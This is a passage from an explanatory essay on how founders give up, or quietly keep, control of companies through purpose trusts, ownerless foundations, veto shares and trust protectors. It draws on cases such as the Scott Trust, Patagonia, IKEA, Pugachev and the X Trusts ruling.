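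The advantage is limited because a purpose trust can still be ended or changed by agreement. In Oregon the committee and enforcers can agree to end the trust, and in Delaware the settlor and the officeholders can rewrite it. Both states move the power to agree from the people who would profit to officeholders, who usually have less to gain from breaking up the trust because they don't automatically share in the property. But a badly written trust document could give them that incentive by naming them or their relatives to receive whatever is left at the end.

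The cost can be serious, as the fortune behind Formosa Plastics, a Taiwanese industrial group, shows. Bermuda purpose trusts hold shares and other assets worth tens of billions of dollars. According to Baker McKenzie's *Wong v. Grand view & others*, a few members of the founding family sit on the boards of the companies that act as trustees, and the same people serve as the trusts' enforcers and protectors. If they neglect the purposes, they would have to sue themselves. (Baker McKenzie acted for a relative who challenged the family's arrangements in a related appeal, so the description comes from one side, but nobody needs to take the firm's view of the family to see the problem with the offices.)

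The related appeal concerned another trust, whose original beneficiaries were members of the family. The trustees removed them and moved the assets into a purpose trust. The Privy Council held in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) that the trustees had misused their power, because its proper use was to further the beneficiaries' interests. The ruling overturned the Bermuda Court of Appeal's decision, according to The Royal Gazette's *Privy Council restores rights of trust beneficiaries*. The relatives could bring the case because they had once been beneficiaries, and they would have had no such claim if the assets had gone into a purpose trust from the start.

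The remaining purpose trusts never had family beneficiaries. The relative who challenged them argued, among other things, that they were void because they mixed charitable and non-charitable aims. The Supreme Court of Bermuda rejected this argument in *Wong Wen Young v Grand View PTC Limited et al* (2022), and according to Appleby the parties were still waiting for the appeal judgment in April 2026. The relative wanted the trusts to fail, and so was a poor substitute for someone who wants the trustees to follow them.

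A carefully written trust document can provide better oversight. Organically Grown Company, an Oregon produce distributor that began as a farmers' cooperative, moved into a Delaware purpose trust in 2018 because its founders feared that a buyer would drop its environmental mission. The company first borrowed money to buy half of its voting shares for the trust, and has since used its earnings to buy more. According to Gary, five groups (employees, farmers, customers, investors and allied organisations) elect the committee that directs the trust. These people deal with the company every week and would notice if its priorities changed.

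But to vote, an employee must have three years' service, pass a written test on the company's mission and governance, and win approval from the company's board or the committee itself. These rules keep out people with no interest in the mission, but also give the insiders some control over who elects them. Still, the arrangement shows that the second half of the trade-off depends heavily on the drafting, because a settlor can bring in people with a stake in the purpose even though the law doesn't supply them.

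### The Scott Trust and the Guardian

The best-known trust for a newspaper's independence is older than any of these statutes. In the 1930s John Russell Scott owned the *Manchester Guardian* and the *Manchester Evening News*. His father, the editor C. P. Scott, and his brother Edward had died in 1932, and he feared that the tax due on his own death would force his family to sell. In 1936 he transferred the ordinary shares to trustees and gave up all financial benefit for himself and his heirs. Gavin Simonds, a barrister who later became Lord Chancellor, warned him that trying to give up a property right in this way was "very repugnant to the law of England".

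From 1936 to 1948, the trust was less independent of Scott than its reputation suggests, because he kept the sole right to appoint trustees. In 1948, after changes in tax law seemed to have exposed the trust, he and the trustees wound it up and created a new one. This time he gave up the right to appoint, and from then on the trustees chose their own successors. He died a few months later.

The trust's hardest test came in 1966, when *The Guardian* was losing money and Laurence Scott, the founder's son and chairman of the newspaper company, tried to merge the paper with *The Times*. The trust's chairman, his cousin Richard Scott, opposed the plan, as did the editor, Alastair Hetherington, and it failed. If Laurence had inherited his father's shares, he could have gone ahead despite their opposition. The trust constrained the founder's heir, but partly because another member of the family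 took its purpose seriously.

In 2008 the trustees wound up the trust again and moved its assets to a company, Scott Trust Limited, which, unlike an English trust of this kind, can go on indefinitely. The company may not pay dividends, and if it is wound up, what remains must go to a body with similar aims or to charity. Its constitution entrenches its core purpose of securing *The Guardian*'s financial and editorial independence in perpetuity. The directors still call themselves trustees, and they also hold the company's shares, so they answer to themselves as shareholders.

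Over the same decades the purpose became narrower. The original trust covered both Manchester papers. By 1992 the trustees had defined their central objective as the independence of *The Guardian*, and in 2010 the group sold the *Manchester Evening News* to the publisher Trinity Mirror. *The Observer*, whose shares had been in Astor's failed trust, joined the group in 1993. In December 2024 the Scott Trust agreed to sell it to Tortoise Media, a much smaller news company, for cash and shares. The sale closed in April 2025, and the Scott Trust kept a stake of about 9 per cent in Tortoise.

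Journalists at both papers went on strike over the sale, and many thought the trust was betraying its commitment to *The Observer*. The trustees could reasonably answer that their entrenched purpose named only *The Guardian*, and that selling a Sunday paper with an uncertain future might well help to secure *The Guardian*. The sale is hard to call a breach of the purpose as it then stood. But the journalists could only strike and protest, because they were not beneficiaries and there was no outside enforcer to take the question to a judge.

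Nearly ninety years on, neither the Scott family nor the trustees have sold *The Guardian*, which is a strong record. The record is much weaker for the other papers and for the legal form, which the people in charge have replaced twice. Through these changes, each set of trustees has continued to treat *The Guardian*'s independence as the point of the job.

### Patagonia

Yvon Chouinard founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia in 1973. In 2022 he, his wife Malinda and their two adult children gave away the company, then worth about $3 billion. The voting shares, which made up 2 per cent of the total, went irrevocably to a new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 per cent had no votes and went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting nature. At the time, the company expected to pay about $100 million a year in dividends.

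The split lets the trust control the company while owning very little of its value. The trust elects the board and must approve changes to the company's charter. The trustees have no profits to fight over, and the nonprofit that gets the profits can't use votes to demand more. The family paid about $17.5 million in gift tax on the voting shares but owed none on the much larger gift to Holdfast. Critics pointed out that the Chouinards had avoided a far bigger tax bill while staying in charge.

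The criticism about control is largely right for the early years. Patagonia said when it announced the transfer that the family would guide the trust, "electing and overseeing its leadership". Family members would also stay on the company's board and guide Holdfast's giving. Like Byrum, the Chouinards cannot take the shares back. But Byrum voted the shares himself, while the Chouinards choose the people who vote them, and those people owe a duty to the trust's purpose. That duty is a real difference from Byrum's arrangement if someone independent can enforce it.

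Holdfast would be the obvious candidate to sue, since it holds nearly all the shares and would lose the most if the trust let the company decline. But the family guides Holdfast as well, so it is unlikely to take the family's chosen overseers to court. For now this may matter little, since the Chouinards have shown more commitment to the purpose than most outsiders would. The risk grows when the founders are gone, because their successors will choose the overseers and may not share the founders' views. How much control the family has given up therefore depends on the trust document, above all on who elects the overseers after the present family members and whether anyone outside their circle can sue.

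## Foundations that own companies

In continental Europe, a founder who wanted to do what the Chouinards did would probably set up a foundation. A foundation is a legal person, like a company, but it has no owners or members, only assets and a purpose. According to the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a proposal for lawmakers, foundations own Novo Nordisk, Bosch, Rolex and the company behind the IKEA brand. Foundations rarely own large businesses in the United States, where a 1969 tax rule, with narrow exceptions, penalises charitable foundations for holding more than 20 per cent of a company.

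### Who holds title and who can complain

If the founder with 60 of her company's 100 votes uses a trust, each change of trustee requires a change to the company's register of shareholders. If she uses a foundation, the foundation is the shareholder and its board casts the votes, so board members can change without affecting legal title to the shares. The Dutch Civil Code defines a foundation as a legal person that "has no members" and pursues an objective stated in its articles, as quoted in Philea's *The Netherlands Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024).

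A foundation ordinarily has no equivalent of a trust beneficiary. In principle, even the people its founder meant to help have no claim to its money. As in a purpose trust, this leaves no beneficiary to hold the board to account. The European Law Institute acknowledges that most foundation boards choose their own successors and face no shareholders. In most European countries, a public agency or a court supervises the board instead. It checks that the board obeys the law and the founder's charter, but does not second-guess its business decisions.

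A foundation's freedom to sell its company depends largely on the wording of its charter. Some foundations own a company only to fund grants, and they can sell it without changing their purpose. Others must keep control of a particular business unless they have compelling reasons to sell. A founder who wants her company to stay independent needs the second kind.

### Founders who can change their minds

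Many European countries require the founder to part with the assets irrevocably, but in Austria a founder can revoke the foundation at will, or change its purpose, if she reserved the right when she created it. Hayden, in *Das Änderungs- und Widerrufsrecht im Privatstiftungsgesetz*, cites a study by the Vienna University of Economics and Business finding that about 62 per cent of Austrian private foundations were subject to a right of revocation. Austria had 2,795 active private foundations in February 2023, according to *Empirische Untersuchung der Stiftungsurkunden österreichischer Privatstiftungen* (2023), a survey of their charters.

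Even the founder's death may not make the gift final. A company can act as co-founder and keep the right to amend the foundation's documents for as long as the company exists (Schindler and Schindler, *Private Wealth 2025*, 2025). Estate planners commonly use this method, although some uncertainty remains about what happens when the company's shares change hands. If the right survives the transfer, whoever controls the company can amend the documents long after the original founder has died.

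Austria based its 1993 statute partly on Liechtenstein's foundation law, which dates from 1926. Marxer & Partner, a Liechtenstein law firm, counts 11,028 foundations there at the end of 2019. Liechtenstein's statute describes a foundation as "legally and economically independent" (translation from Philea's *Liechtenstein Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*, 2024), but it also lets a founder reserve the right to revoke the foundation or freely change its purpose. In *Liechtenstein Foundations* (2022), Jakob raises the possibility that a court will call such a foundation a sham or disregard it, much as the Privy Council disregarded Mr Webb's trust.

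According to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), a founder who wants these rights must write them into the foundation's statutes, so anyone who can obtain the statutes can check whether the founder has them. Public supervision is less helpful. According to *An Overview of the Liechtenstein Foundation* (Bergt, 2023), the supervisory authority covers foundations for the public benefit, but covers private ones only if they have been made subject to it.

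### Denmark's stricter rule

Danish law has no trusts, and its foundations allow the founder much less control. *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, 2024) lists irrevocable separation from the founder as part of the statutory definition of a foundation. A founder and her relatives may sit on the board but may not together hold a majority. In Germany, a founder can keep the right to appoint the whole board.

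A Danish founder cannot veto a change of purpose either. She may reserve a right to consent to certain decisions, such as the sale of a particular asset, but this right can be removed with the foundation authority's approval if circumstances require it. The rule stops her from steering the foundation, but it also means that only the board and the state can defend her original purpose.

The Danish Business Authority, a state agency, oversees foundations that own companies. It reviews a foundation's charter before registering the foundation. It must approve any decision that could put the foundation's existence at risk, and it can remove board members who break the rules. The authority, the board, the founder and anyone to whom the charter gives a special interest can also sue those members. People who only receive grants normally cannot.

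The European Law Institute says the Danish authority has particularly extensive powers but uses them sparingly. It also warns that an authority with excessive powers can expose foundations to political capture and expropriation. Danish law relies on officials to block most of the ways a founder could take back control, which leaves open the possibility of regaining control through the state.

### The stichting and the guardian

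A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, can bind its founder tightly or loosely, depending on its articles. According to Houthoff, a Dutch law firm, the foundation's powers generally lie with its board, and the articles can let outsiders appoint and dismiss board members or let the board choose its own. The European Law Institute lists the Netherlands, Austria and Liechtenstein as countries where a founder can reserve the right to change the charter, including the purpose, without state approval.

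The Netherlands relies mainly on courts for enforcement. A court can remove board members at the request of the public prosecutor or an interested party. Kuipers, in *Who can intervene in the organisation of a foundation?*, reports a Dutch Supreme Court ruling that a person who was never a director may count as an interested party. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether this applicant qualified. Outsiders may therefore get a hearing, but they have to notice the problem and bring the case themselves.

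Jersey, whose trust law descends from England's, added foundations through the States of Jersey's *Foundations (Jersey) Law 2009*. A council runs the foundation, and a guardian makes sure the council carries out its objects. According to Ogier, the same person generally cannot do both jobs, but the law makes an exception for the founder, who can therefore help run the foundation and also oversee how it is run. Mondaq's *Jersey foundations* explains that when the founder dies, any rights she reserved pass to the guardian unless the documents provide otherwise.

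Collas Crill's *The supervisory jurisdiction of the court and foundations* describes a foundation in which one company was a co-founder, the sole beneficiary and the owner of the guardian. This arrangement is fine if the foundation exists to look after that company's money, but a guardian owned by a founder gives outsiders no assurance that the founder has given up control. Jersey's Royal Court can still order a foundation to comply with the law, and a report to the States Assembly, the island's parliament, lists the attorney general and creditors among those who can apply to the court.

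### How Danish foundation-owned firms have fared

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical comparison. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) studied 394 of them from 2003 to 2012. An industrial foundation's main goal is to preserve a business, so the researchers left out foundations for which business was secondary. They also left out financial firms and very small ones, and compared the rest with about 50,000 other Danish companies. The foundation-owned firms averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 for companies in general, so the researchers also compared them separately with large firms and with family firms.

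The largest owner's stake was steadier under foundation ownership in all three comparisons. Foundation-owned firms also carried less debt, with equity covering 52 per cent of their assets against 42 per cent elsewhere. Fewer of their managers left, once the researchers allowed for the number each firm employed. After a loss-making year, however, their managers were more likely to leave than those of family firms, so foundation-owned firms did not simply protect their managers.

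Foundation-owned firms had an estimated 30 per cent chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other firms. Part of this gap arises because founders typically hand over a company some 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed earlier could not become foundation-owned. But the gap remains among firms that had already reached 30. By the age of 60, 30 per cent of the foundation-owned firms had gone, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

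The researchers counted a firm as gone if it closed or if another company absorbed it. Industrial foundations exist partly to prevent takeovers, so the survival figures partly measure how well they do that. The figures are useful to a founder who wants to know whether her shares will stay where she puts them, but they are weaker evidence that foundations run companies well. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen's claim that they live five times longer than other types of companies. The advantage over family firms looks much less certain, since the 2018 study found no significant difference in how often the two groups closed or merged during the ten years.

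Selection makes all of these results hard to interpret. Thomsen and colleagues think founders very likely choose a foundation because it suits the company they already have. A profitable firm that plans for the long term and has little debt may be both more likely to survive and more likely to end up owned by a foundation. Foundation ownership also suits companies that can finance their own growth, and it developed in a country with high taxes on private wealth and little corruption. The study cannot show what would happen to a fast-growing company that needs huge amounts of outside capital.

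It also did not test economic performance. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) had found that among Denmark's 300 largest companies, those owned by foundations did slightly better than others between 1982 and 1992. A newer study of 28 countries, described in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, found that foundation-owned companies had higher environmental and social ratings and competitive finances. These results count against the fear that a company will decay without owners who want profits, but they do not show that a foundation would improve a given company.

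Thomsen and his colleagues at Copenhagen Business School did much of this research, and foundations that own companies have funded some of the later work. The Novo Nordisk and Interogo foundations, for example, helped pay for the European Law Institute's model law, which Thomsen co-wrote. The survival figures are too large to dismiss for that reason, but a replication by researchers with no such ties would be valuable.

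### The Kamprads and IKEA

Stable ownership is also a poor guide to who influences the board. *Foundation Ownership at IKEA* (2023) describes how Ingvar Kamprad, IKEA's founder, divided his business into three groups in the 1980s as part of a planned succession. His family owns one, Ikano, which runs IKEA stores in several countries under franchise. Foundations took over the other two. Ingka runs most of the stores, and the Interogo Foundation in Liechtenstein came to own the IKEA brand and concept.

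Interogo Foundation's *Enterprise foundation* states that the Kamprad family is irrevocably excluded from any benefit, apart from ordinary pay or fees for working for the foundation's businesses. It concludes that the family neither owns nor controls the foundation. But the foundation intends to offer the family places on its advisory council for generations, always in a minority. The family has held one of the council's seven seats and one of the five seats on the board of Ingka's foundation.

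With one seat in seven, the Kamprad family cannot win a vote alone, but the seat gives it information and a regular hearing, and colleagues may well give extra weight to a Kamprad's views. According to the Interogo Foundation, Ingvar Kamprad sat on the council and had the right to appoint its members until 2013, when he gave up both. He died five years later. Since 2013, each departing member has nominated a successor, and the council has voted on the nomination. A departing Kamprad can therefore propose another Kamprad, and the first council to vote under this system was made up of members whom Ingvar had been entitled to choose.

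In 2023 the foundation split in two, and a new Inter IKEA Foundation became the ultimate owner of the IKEA business. The purpose may well have survived intact, but the split shows that the people who run an ownerless foundation can transfer its main asset to a different legal person, as the Scott Trust's trustees did in 2008.

### Ecosia's veto share

Christian Kroll, who founded the search engine Ecosia to pay for planting trees, gave up much less. In 2018 he and his co-owner, Tim Schumacher, wanted to make it impossible ever to sell the company. They considered turning it into a German non-profit, but Stewards.gr, a Greek organisation that promotes such arrangements, explains that a non-profit could in theory become a for-profit company again and be sold. A foundation would have been more secure, but expensive and less flexible.

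Ecosia's owners, Kroll and Schumacher, chose a veto share, or golden share, with help from the Purpose Foundation. An outside body holds this share and can use it to block a sale or another breach of the agreed principles, while the people who run the company keep the ordinary votes. In Ecosia's *Trees not profits*, Kroll thanks Schumacher for waiving his right to recover any of his investment. Euronews (2022) reports that, under the new rules, shares cannot be sold at a profit or owned by people outside the firm. Kroll gave up the chance to get rich from a sale and stayed on as chief executive.

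Koele's *Stewardship Ownership Foundation* calls this the "light model" and says that it locks in a company's mission, whereas a Danish foundation locks in both the mission and the assets. Even the claim about the mission is too strong, because the veto can stop a buyer from ending the tree planting but probably could not stop Ecosia's own managers from planting fewer trees and spending the money on the search engine.

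Purpose, which holds the veto, has no stake in a sale of Ecosia, so a high offer gives it no reason to agree. But it relies on the companies in which it holds veto shares to pay for its reviews of their shareholder resolutions and annual accounts. Those companies also elect an Entrepreneurs' Council, whose consent Purpose needs before it can change the principles. If one company wanted to sell, the others would have little reason to help it. The veto would be in more danger if many of them wanted looser rules at the same time.

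### Which exits hold

The first requirement for a lasting exit is that the founder keeps no rights over the foundation, including the right to choose its board. A supervisor who enforces the charter cannot help if the charter allows the founder to revoke the gift. A founder who appoints the board may not need to revoke the gift, because her appointees can run the company as she wishes.

Once the founder has left, the board could change the purpose to suit itself, or do what she wants out of loyalty. Outside supervision is the main defence against a self-serving change of purpose, and it works best when the supervisor can act without waiting for a complaint. It is weaker against loyalty, because a board can follow her advice without breaching the charter. Denmark's limit on family seats helps, but independent members who admire her may still do what she wants.

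A veto held by a body with no stake is cheaper and works well for a single, visible event such as a sale. It would be much harder to use against a gradual loss of purpose, which may never come to a vote. The founder with 60 votes could use a veto share to prove that she will never sell, and still choose every director. To prove that she no longer runs the company, she would also have to give up those votes. Danish law offers stronger assurance that she has done so than an Austrian foundation she can revoke.

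## Protectors and enforcers

A protector holds powers over a trust without being its trustee. Settlors often have a sensible reason to appoint one, because the trustee of an offshore trust is usually a local company that has never met the family. For example, a settlor who uses a trustee company in Bermuda can give a friend who knows her children the final say on large payments. Protectors have been common in offshore trusts since the mid to late 1980s, according to the Privy Council judgment *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026).

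A protector's powers vary from trust to trust. The protector can often veto payments of capital, remove trustees and appoint new ones, add or exclude beneficiaries, and approve a move to another country's law. Some trust documents also require the protector's consent before anyone amends the terms or ends the trust.

The office of protector is probably the most common formal way for a settlor to regain control over an irrevocable trust. Advisers routinely offer it, and the settlor can often hold it herself. How much control she regains depends mainly on whether her powers are fiduciary, meaning she must use them for the trust's purposes, or personal, meaning she may use them for her own. For example, a protector with a personal veto could block a payment to her niece to keep the money available for herself.

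Trust documents often leave unclear whether a protector owes fiduciary duties, and courts don't always follow the wording when it is clear. In a 2013 Bermuda case that Briggs and Richards discuss, the trust document stated that the protector, who was also the main beneficiary, owed nobody a fiduciary duty. The court still held that he had to use his veto over the release of information in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. In 2017, an English judge decided that a protector's powers were entirely personal.

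### Pugachev's five trusts

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank, once among Russia's largest private banks, which went into insolvent liquidation in 2010. The state agency acting as liquidator accused him of taking very large sums from the bank. Pugachev said the Russian state had seized his businesses, and he fled the country in January 2011. *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (Birss, 2017) describes how a New Zealand solicitor drew up a trust that December for a London house that had cost £12 million. The trustee was a newly formed New Zealand company, and the beneficiaries included Pugachev, his partner and his children. Pugachev was also the first protector, and his adult son Victor was next in line.

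By 2013 there were five such trusts, holding about $95 million in assets, according to Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts*. Victor had nominally put in most of the property. Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* explains that the judge still treated Pugachev as the settlor, because the assets came from him and Victor was his nominee.

Most of Pugachev's powers as protector were vetoes. Mondaq's *The purgative effect of the Pugachev judgment* explains that the trustees could do little without his consent. He could also add beneficiaries and replace the trustees, with or without cause.

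The liquidator wanted the trust assets to pay a debt of more than $1 billion, so Mr Justice Birss had to decide whether they still belonged to Pugachev. He read the trust documents as giving Pugachev, the protector, personal rather than fiduciary powers, which Pugachev could use without regard to the other beneficiaries. Because Pugachev was also a beneficiary, he could refuse every payment to anyone else and replace the trustees until he found some who would pay him. The judge concluded that Pugachev had never given up ownership, which he could keep without a power to revoke the trusts.

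The result depended on who held the office as well as on the wording. According to Macfarlanes, the same powers can be personal or fiduciary depending on who the protector is. Collas Crill suggests the outcome might have been different if the protector had been a third party.

Birss also ruled for the liquidator on two alternative grounds: that the trusts were shams, and that Pugachev had meant to put the assets beyond his creditors' reach. Birss held that the creditors could have the assets but, as Bedell Cristin's *Sham trusts, the High Court and Putin's banker* notes, he put off deciding on the exact orders.

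The case is weaker evidence about protectors in general because, on the alternative grounds, Pugachev would have lost even if his powers had been fiduciary. The facts were also unusually bad for him. The bank's former head of legal and the manager of his family office had roles in running the trusts, and HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017) reports that both had always acted on his instructions. A judge might well read the same powers as fiduciary if the trustees were independent and no creditors were pursuing the settlor.

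### Can a protector refuse a reasonable proposal?

Even when a protector has fiduciary duties, lawyers have disagreed about what a power of consent allows. If the trustees want to give a 21-year-old beneficiary £5 million, a protector with what lawyers call the wider role may refuse because she thinks it is too much too soon. Under the narrow role, she may refuse only if the trustees are acting improperly, for example because no reasonable trustee would make the payment.

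The leading dispute concerned the X Trusts, a group of family trusts worth billions of pounds. They own a large block of shares in a company the judges call OpCo. The trustees added protectors in the early to mid-1990s, when the family moved most of the trusts' administration from England to Bermuda. Two Jersey companies now fill that role. The trustees need the protectors' consent to pay out capital and to sell or vote the OpCo shares.

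In 2017 the trustees proposed dividing everything between two branches of the family, starting from a two-thirds to one-third split. The protectors thought the split was unfair and worried that OpCo's shares would lose value if the branches could not agree on how to vote and sell them. When the protectors indicated that they would refuse, the trustees asked the Bermuda courts whether protectors could block a proposal that reasonable trustees were entitled to make.

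The Supreme Court of Bermuda held in 2021 that a protector could not reject the trustees' decisions on the merits, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2023. They reasoned that the power to deal with the property belonged to the trustees, and that a protector with such a veto would be the ultimate decision-maker instead of a watchdog. The judges also feared deadlock. If the protector may only check whether a proposal is proper, a court can resolve a dispute by ruling on that question, but it has no obvious way to choose between two reasonable opinions on the merits.

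Within weeks of the first Bermuda ruling, the Royal Court of Jersey took the opposite view in a case about the Piedmont and Riviera trusts. It reasoned that a settlor who only wanted someone to check whether the trustees were being rational would have little reason to appoint a trusted friend, because a lawyer would do that better and a court could do it anyway. The court also held that a protector who is deciding whether to consent can demand the trustees' detailed reasons, which beneficiaries generally cannot. But the protector may not announce that she will consent only to the decision she would have made herself.

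The Privy Council adopted the wider role in March 2026. Briggs and Richards thought the Bermuda courts had started from the wrong question. They reasoned that a person whose consent is required has a veto she can use as she sees fit, unless the document or the general law restrains her, and compared her to a landlord whose tenant wants to keep a pet. The X Trusts' protectors had to obey ordinary fiduciary duties, but nothing in the documents limited them to checking for improper conduct.

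Other clauses supported the same reading. The protectors could waive the need for their consent, even permanently. If they disagreed among themselves, the trustees could go ahead after hearing their views. Such clauses would be strange if the protectors' job was to stop unlawful acts. Briggs and Richards replied that a settlor who creates a veto accepts the risk of deadlock, and that the trustees and protectors have a duty to look for common ground.

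The textual argument is strong, but deadlock is a real risk. Mondaq's *In the Representation of Summit Services* describes a Jersey case in which the trustee and the protector made competing decisions. The law firm Stewarts reports that a court declined to direct a protector to consent or to break the deadlock for the trustee.

The ruling only sets a default, so a settlor can still write the narrow role into her trust. It matters well beyond Bermuda because the Privy Council is the final court for other offshore centres, including Cayman (Cayman Compass, *Privy Council ruling has major implications for Cayman's trusts*, 2026). In those places, a clause that merely requires the protector's consent will now usually let the protector refuse on the merits.

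A fiduciary protector must act for the beneficiaries, not the settlor. In 2012 the Jersey court removed a protector who saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". A protector also may not use a veto over one matter to extract concessions on another. These limits should stop a protector from openly obeying the settlor, but one who sincerely shares her opinions can still refuse whatever she would have refused.

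### The enforcer of a purpose trust

The enforcer of a purpose trust is in a weaker position than a protector with a veto. Trustees who need a protector's consent must get it before they act, whereas an enforcer usually has to discover a breach and then sue.

The settlor normally names the first enforcer in the trust document, which can also say who chooses the next one. If only the enforcer can sue, as Delaware allows, whoever chooses the enforcer may determine whether anyone ever sues.

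Pay and dismissal can also compromise the enforcer's independence. If the trustees set her fee, she depends on the people she may have to sue, and if the founder pays it, she depends on the founder. A fixed fee from the trust's property is better, as long as she can also recover her legal costs. A trust that owns only voting shares may have no income to cover the fee or those costs. She also needs protection from dismissal, which Oregon's default rule does not give her.

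A vacancy can be worse than a weak enforcer. Under the X Trusts' documents, the need for consent lapses while there is no protector. When a trust could not work without a protector, an Isle of Man court held that it could appoint one itself. If a Cayman STAR trust has no enforcer, nobody has standing to sue until one is appointed. Delaware's Court of Chancery can fill a vacancy, but someone has to tell the court about it, and a settlor who hopes to rewrite the purpose without an enforcer's consent has a reason to leave the office empty.

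A settlor who makes herself the enforcer cannot order the trustees to do anything. But if only she can sue, she can threaten to sue over breaches she dislikes and ignore those that suit her, which is almost the same as permitting them. An enforcer should therefore have a duty to act, and someone else should be able to ask a court to replace an enforcer who fails to.

### How the founder gets her 60 votes back

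Suppose the founder puts her 60 of the company's 100 votes into an irrevocable trust with three trustees. As protector, she keeps only the power to remove trustees and appoint new ones.

She needs two of the three trustees on her side, so she has to replace two if none of them agrees with her about who should run the company, but only one if another already does. The new majority then casts all 60 votes and chooses the whole board, as she did before the transfer. She may not have to replace anyone, because trustees who want to stay have a reason to find out what she would like.

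A veto over the trustees' votes, like the one the X Trusts' protectors have over OpCo's shares, would give her less power. She could stop the trustees from electing new directors but could not choose any herself. If the company's rules require holders of most of the votes to be present for a meeting to be valid, the owners of the other 40 could not elect anyone on their own. The directors she chose before the transfer might then stay in office.

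Jersey law limits the power to replace trustees by treating it as fiduciary, even when a protector holds it (Walkers, *Out with the old and in with the new*, 2025). Birt (2015), in *Representation of Jasmine Trustees Limited*, applied that rule to an earlier dispute over the Piedmont and Riviera trusts. The protector was the father of the family that benefited from the trusts. In 2010 he had refused to let his daughter have trust money to extend the lease on her London flat unless she signed away her claims to much of the family's property. The trustee of the larger trust lent her £850,000 instead.

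In January 2014 the father removed the trustees of both trusts without warning and appointed a New Zealand company. The old trustees could not get satisfactory answers about its experience or finances, so they asked the court what to do. Birt held that the father had to act in good faith for the beneficiaries as a whole, consider what was relevant, avoid ulterior purposes, and reach a decision that a reasonable person could have reached. The father had apparently not looked into the company's suitability. The court declared the appointment invalid, which made the removal of the old trustees invalid too.

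The founder could probably pass this test without giving up much control. She might replace two trustees with a retired judge and a respected executive who share her views about the company. A reasonable person could choose them. If she replaced the trustees only to get her way on the board, her purpose would be improper, but that would be hard to prove, especially if the trust document lets her remove trustees without cause.

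The founder would also face fewer opponents than the father did. His daughter, a beneficiary, objected to the new trustee. If the founder's trust is a purpose trust, it has no beneficiary to object. The dismissed trustees could go to court, as the Jersey trustees did, but only if they were willing to litigate to keep their positions.

### Testing the safeguards

A common precaution is to bar the settlor and her relatives from serving as protector. The Piedmont trust, the larger of the two, barred a long list of relatives, except the father's children. When he stepped down in 2014, his two sons took over as protectors of both trusts. The elder had said in evidence that for years he and his siblings signed papers their father had prepared "with little or no explanation". Their sister argued that the brothers would do whatever he asked. The court set their appointments aside too, according to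 XXIV Old Buildings' *Royal Court of Jersey sets aside trustee and protector appointments*.

Without the exception, the ban would have kept out the sons, but not people like Pugachev's lawyer and the manager of his family office. A ban on "the settlor" can even miss the person who is supposed to be giving up control. The formal settlor of the Piedmont trust was the father's godson, although the money seems to have come from the father's family. A better clause names the person giving up control and also excludes her employees, her advisers and anyone she has recently paid, though it cannot exclude everyone who admires her.

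The trust document can also state that the protector's powers are fiduciary. Addleshaw Goddard's *The Pugachev tale* predicted that more documents would do so after the Pugachev case. The statement is worth including because it gives a court clear grounds to intervene, but it may not change how a protector behaves. The Piedmont document contained such a statement, and the father still dismissed the trustees. The court ruled almost 20 months later, and in that time a company might have elected a new board and sold its main business.

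Courts can also remove protectors. In a 2015 Guernsey case, the court applied principles much like those for removing trustees, according to Law Journals' *Re The K Trust Guernsey Judgment 31/2015*. Mondaq's *Removal of a protector* describes a later Guernsey case in which the court removed and replaced several protectors. This power helps only if someone with standing applies to the court, which is least likely in a purpose trust whose enforcer is the founder's friend.

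Limiting the power to replace trustees is more promising. The X Trusts' protectors can replace trustees only in an emergency, but this limit is weaker than it looks because the protectors decide in their "sole and absolute discretion" whether there is an emergency. The founder's document could require a court to agree that a trustee has seriously misbehaved before the protectors can replace that trustee.

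The trust deed could also separate the power to remove trustees from the power to appoint them, and give the founder neither. If an independent body can dismiss a trustee but the remaining trustees choose the replacement, nobody can create a new majority alone. The drawback is that poor trustees become harder to replace, and being able to replace them is a large part of why people appoint protectors. A founder who is nervous about her first trustees could keep the power to replace them for a few years and have it expire automatically, but she would not give up control of the board until then.

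## How trustees come under outside influence

Trustee capture occurs when trustees formally hold power but use it as someone else wishes. They may defer to the settlor, to the managers of the company whose shares they hold, or to a politician who helped them get the job. A settlor has no reason to replace trustees who already do what she wants.

Trustees may be captured without breaking any rule. A trustee who simply obeys the settlor does commit a breach, because trustees must make their own decisions. Studer (2016) cites *Turner v Turner*, in which a farmer appointed family friends who never realised that they had any discretion as trustees. But a trustee who considers each of the settlor's requests before agreeing has done her duty, even if she agrees every time. An outsider who sees only the votes cannot tell whether the trustees considered the requests or simply obeyed.

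The brothers Sam and Charles Wyly created trusts in the Isle of Man between 1992 and 1996, with professional firms as trustees. Their family lawyer and the finance chief of their family office served as protectors and passed the brothers' investment "recommendations" to the trustees. Scheindlin (2014), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Wyly et al*, found that most, if not all, of the trustees' transactions followed these recommendations. In October 1999, for example, Sam's son negotiated a bet of about $40 million on shares in a company the brothers had co-founded, the brothers approved the terms, and the trustees signed.

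The Wyly brothers' lawyer admitted that the trustees almost always followed the brothers' recommendations about four companies, but said the Wylys knew these companies better than anyone in the world. An honest trustee might well defer to such people. American courts had previously refused to treat a settlor as trustee merely because he could persuade the real one (Akers, 2014, *Resurrection of "De Facto Trustee" Concept*). By the time Judge Scheindlin refused to treat the Wylys' trustees as independent for tax purposes, they had been following the brothers' recommendations for more than a decade.

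### How influence reaches a trustee

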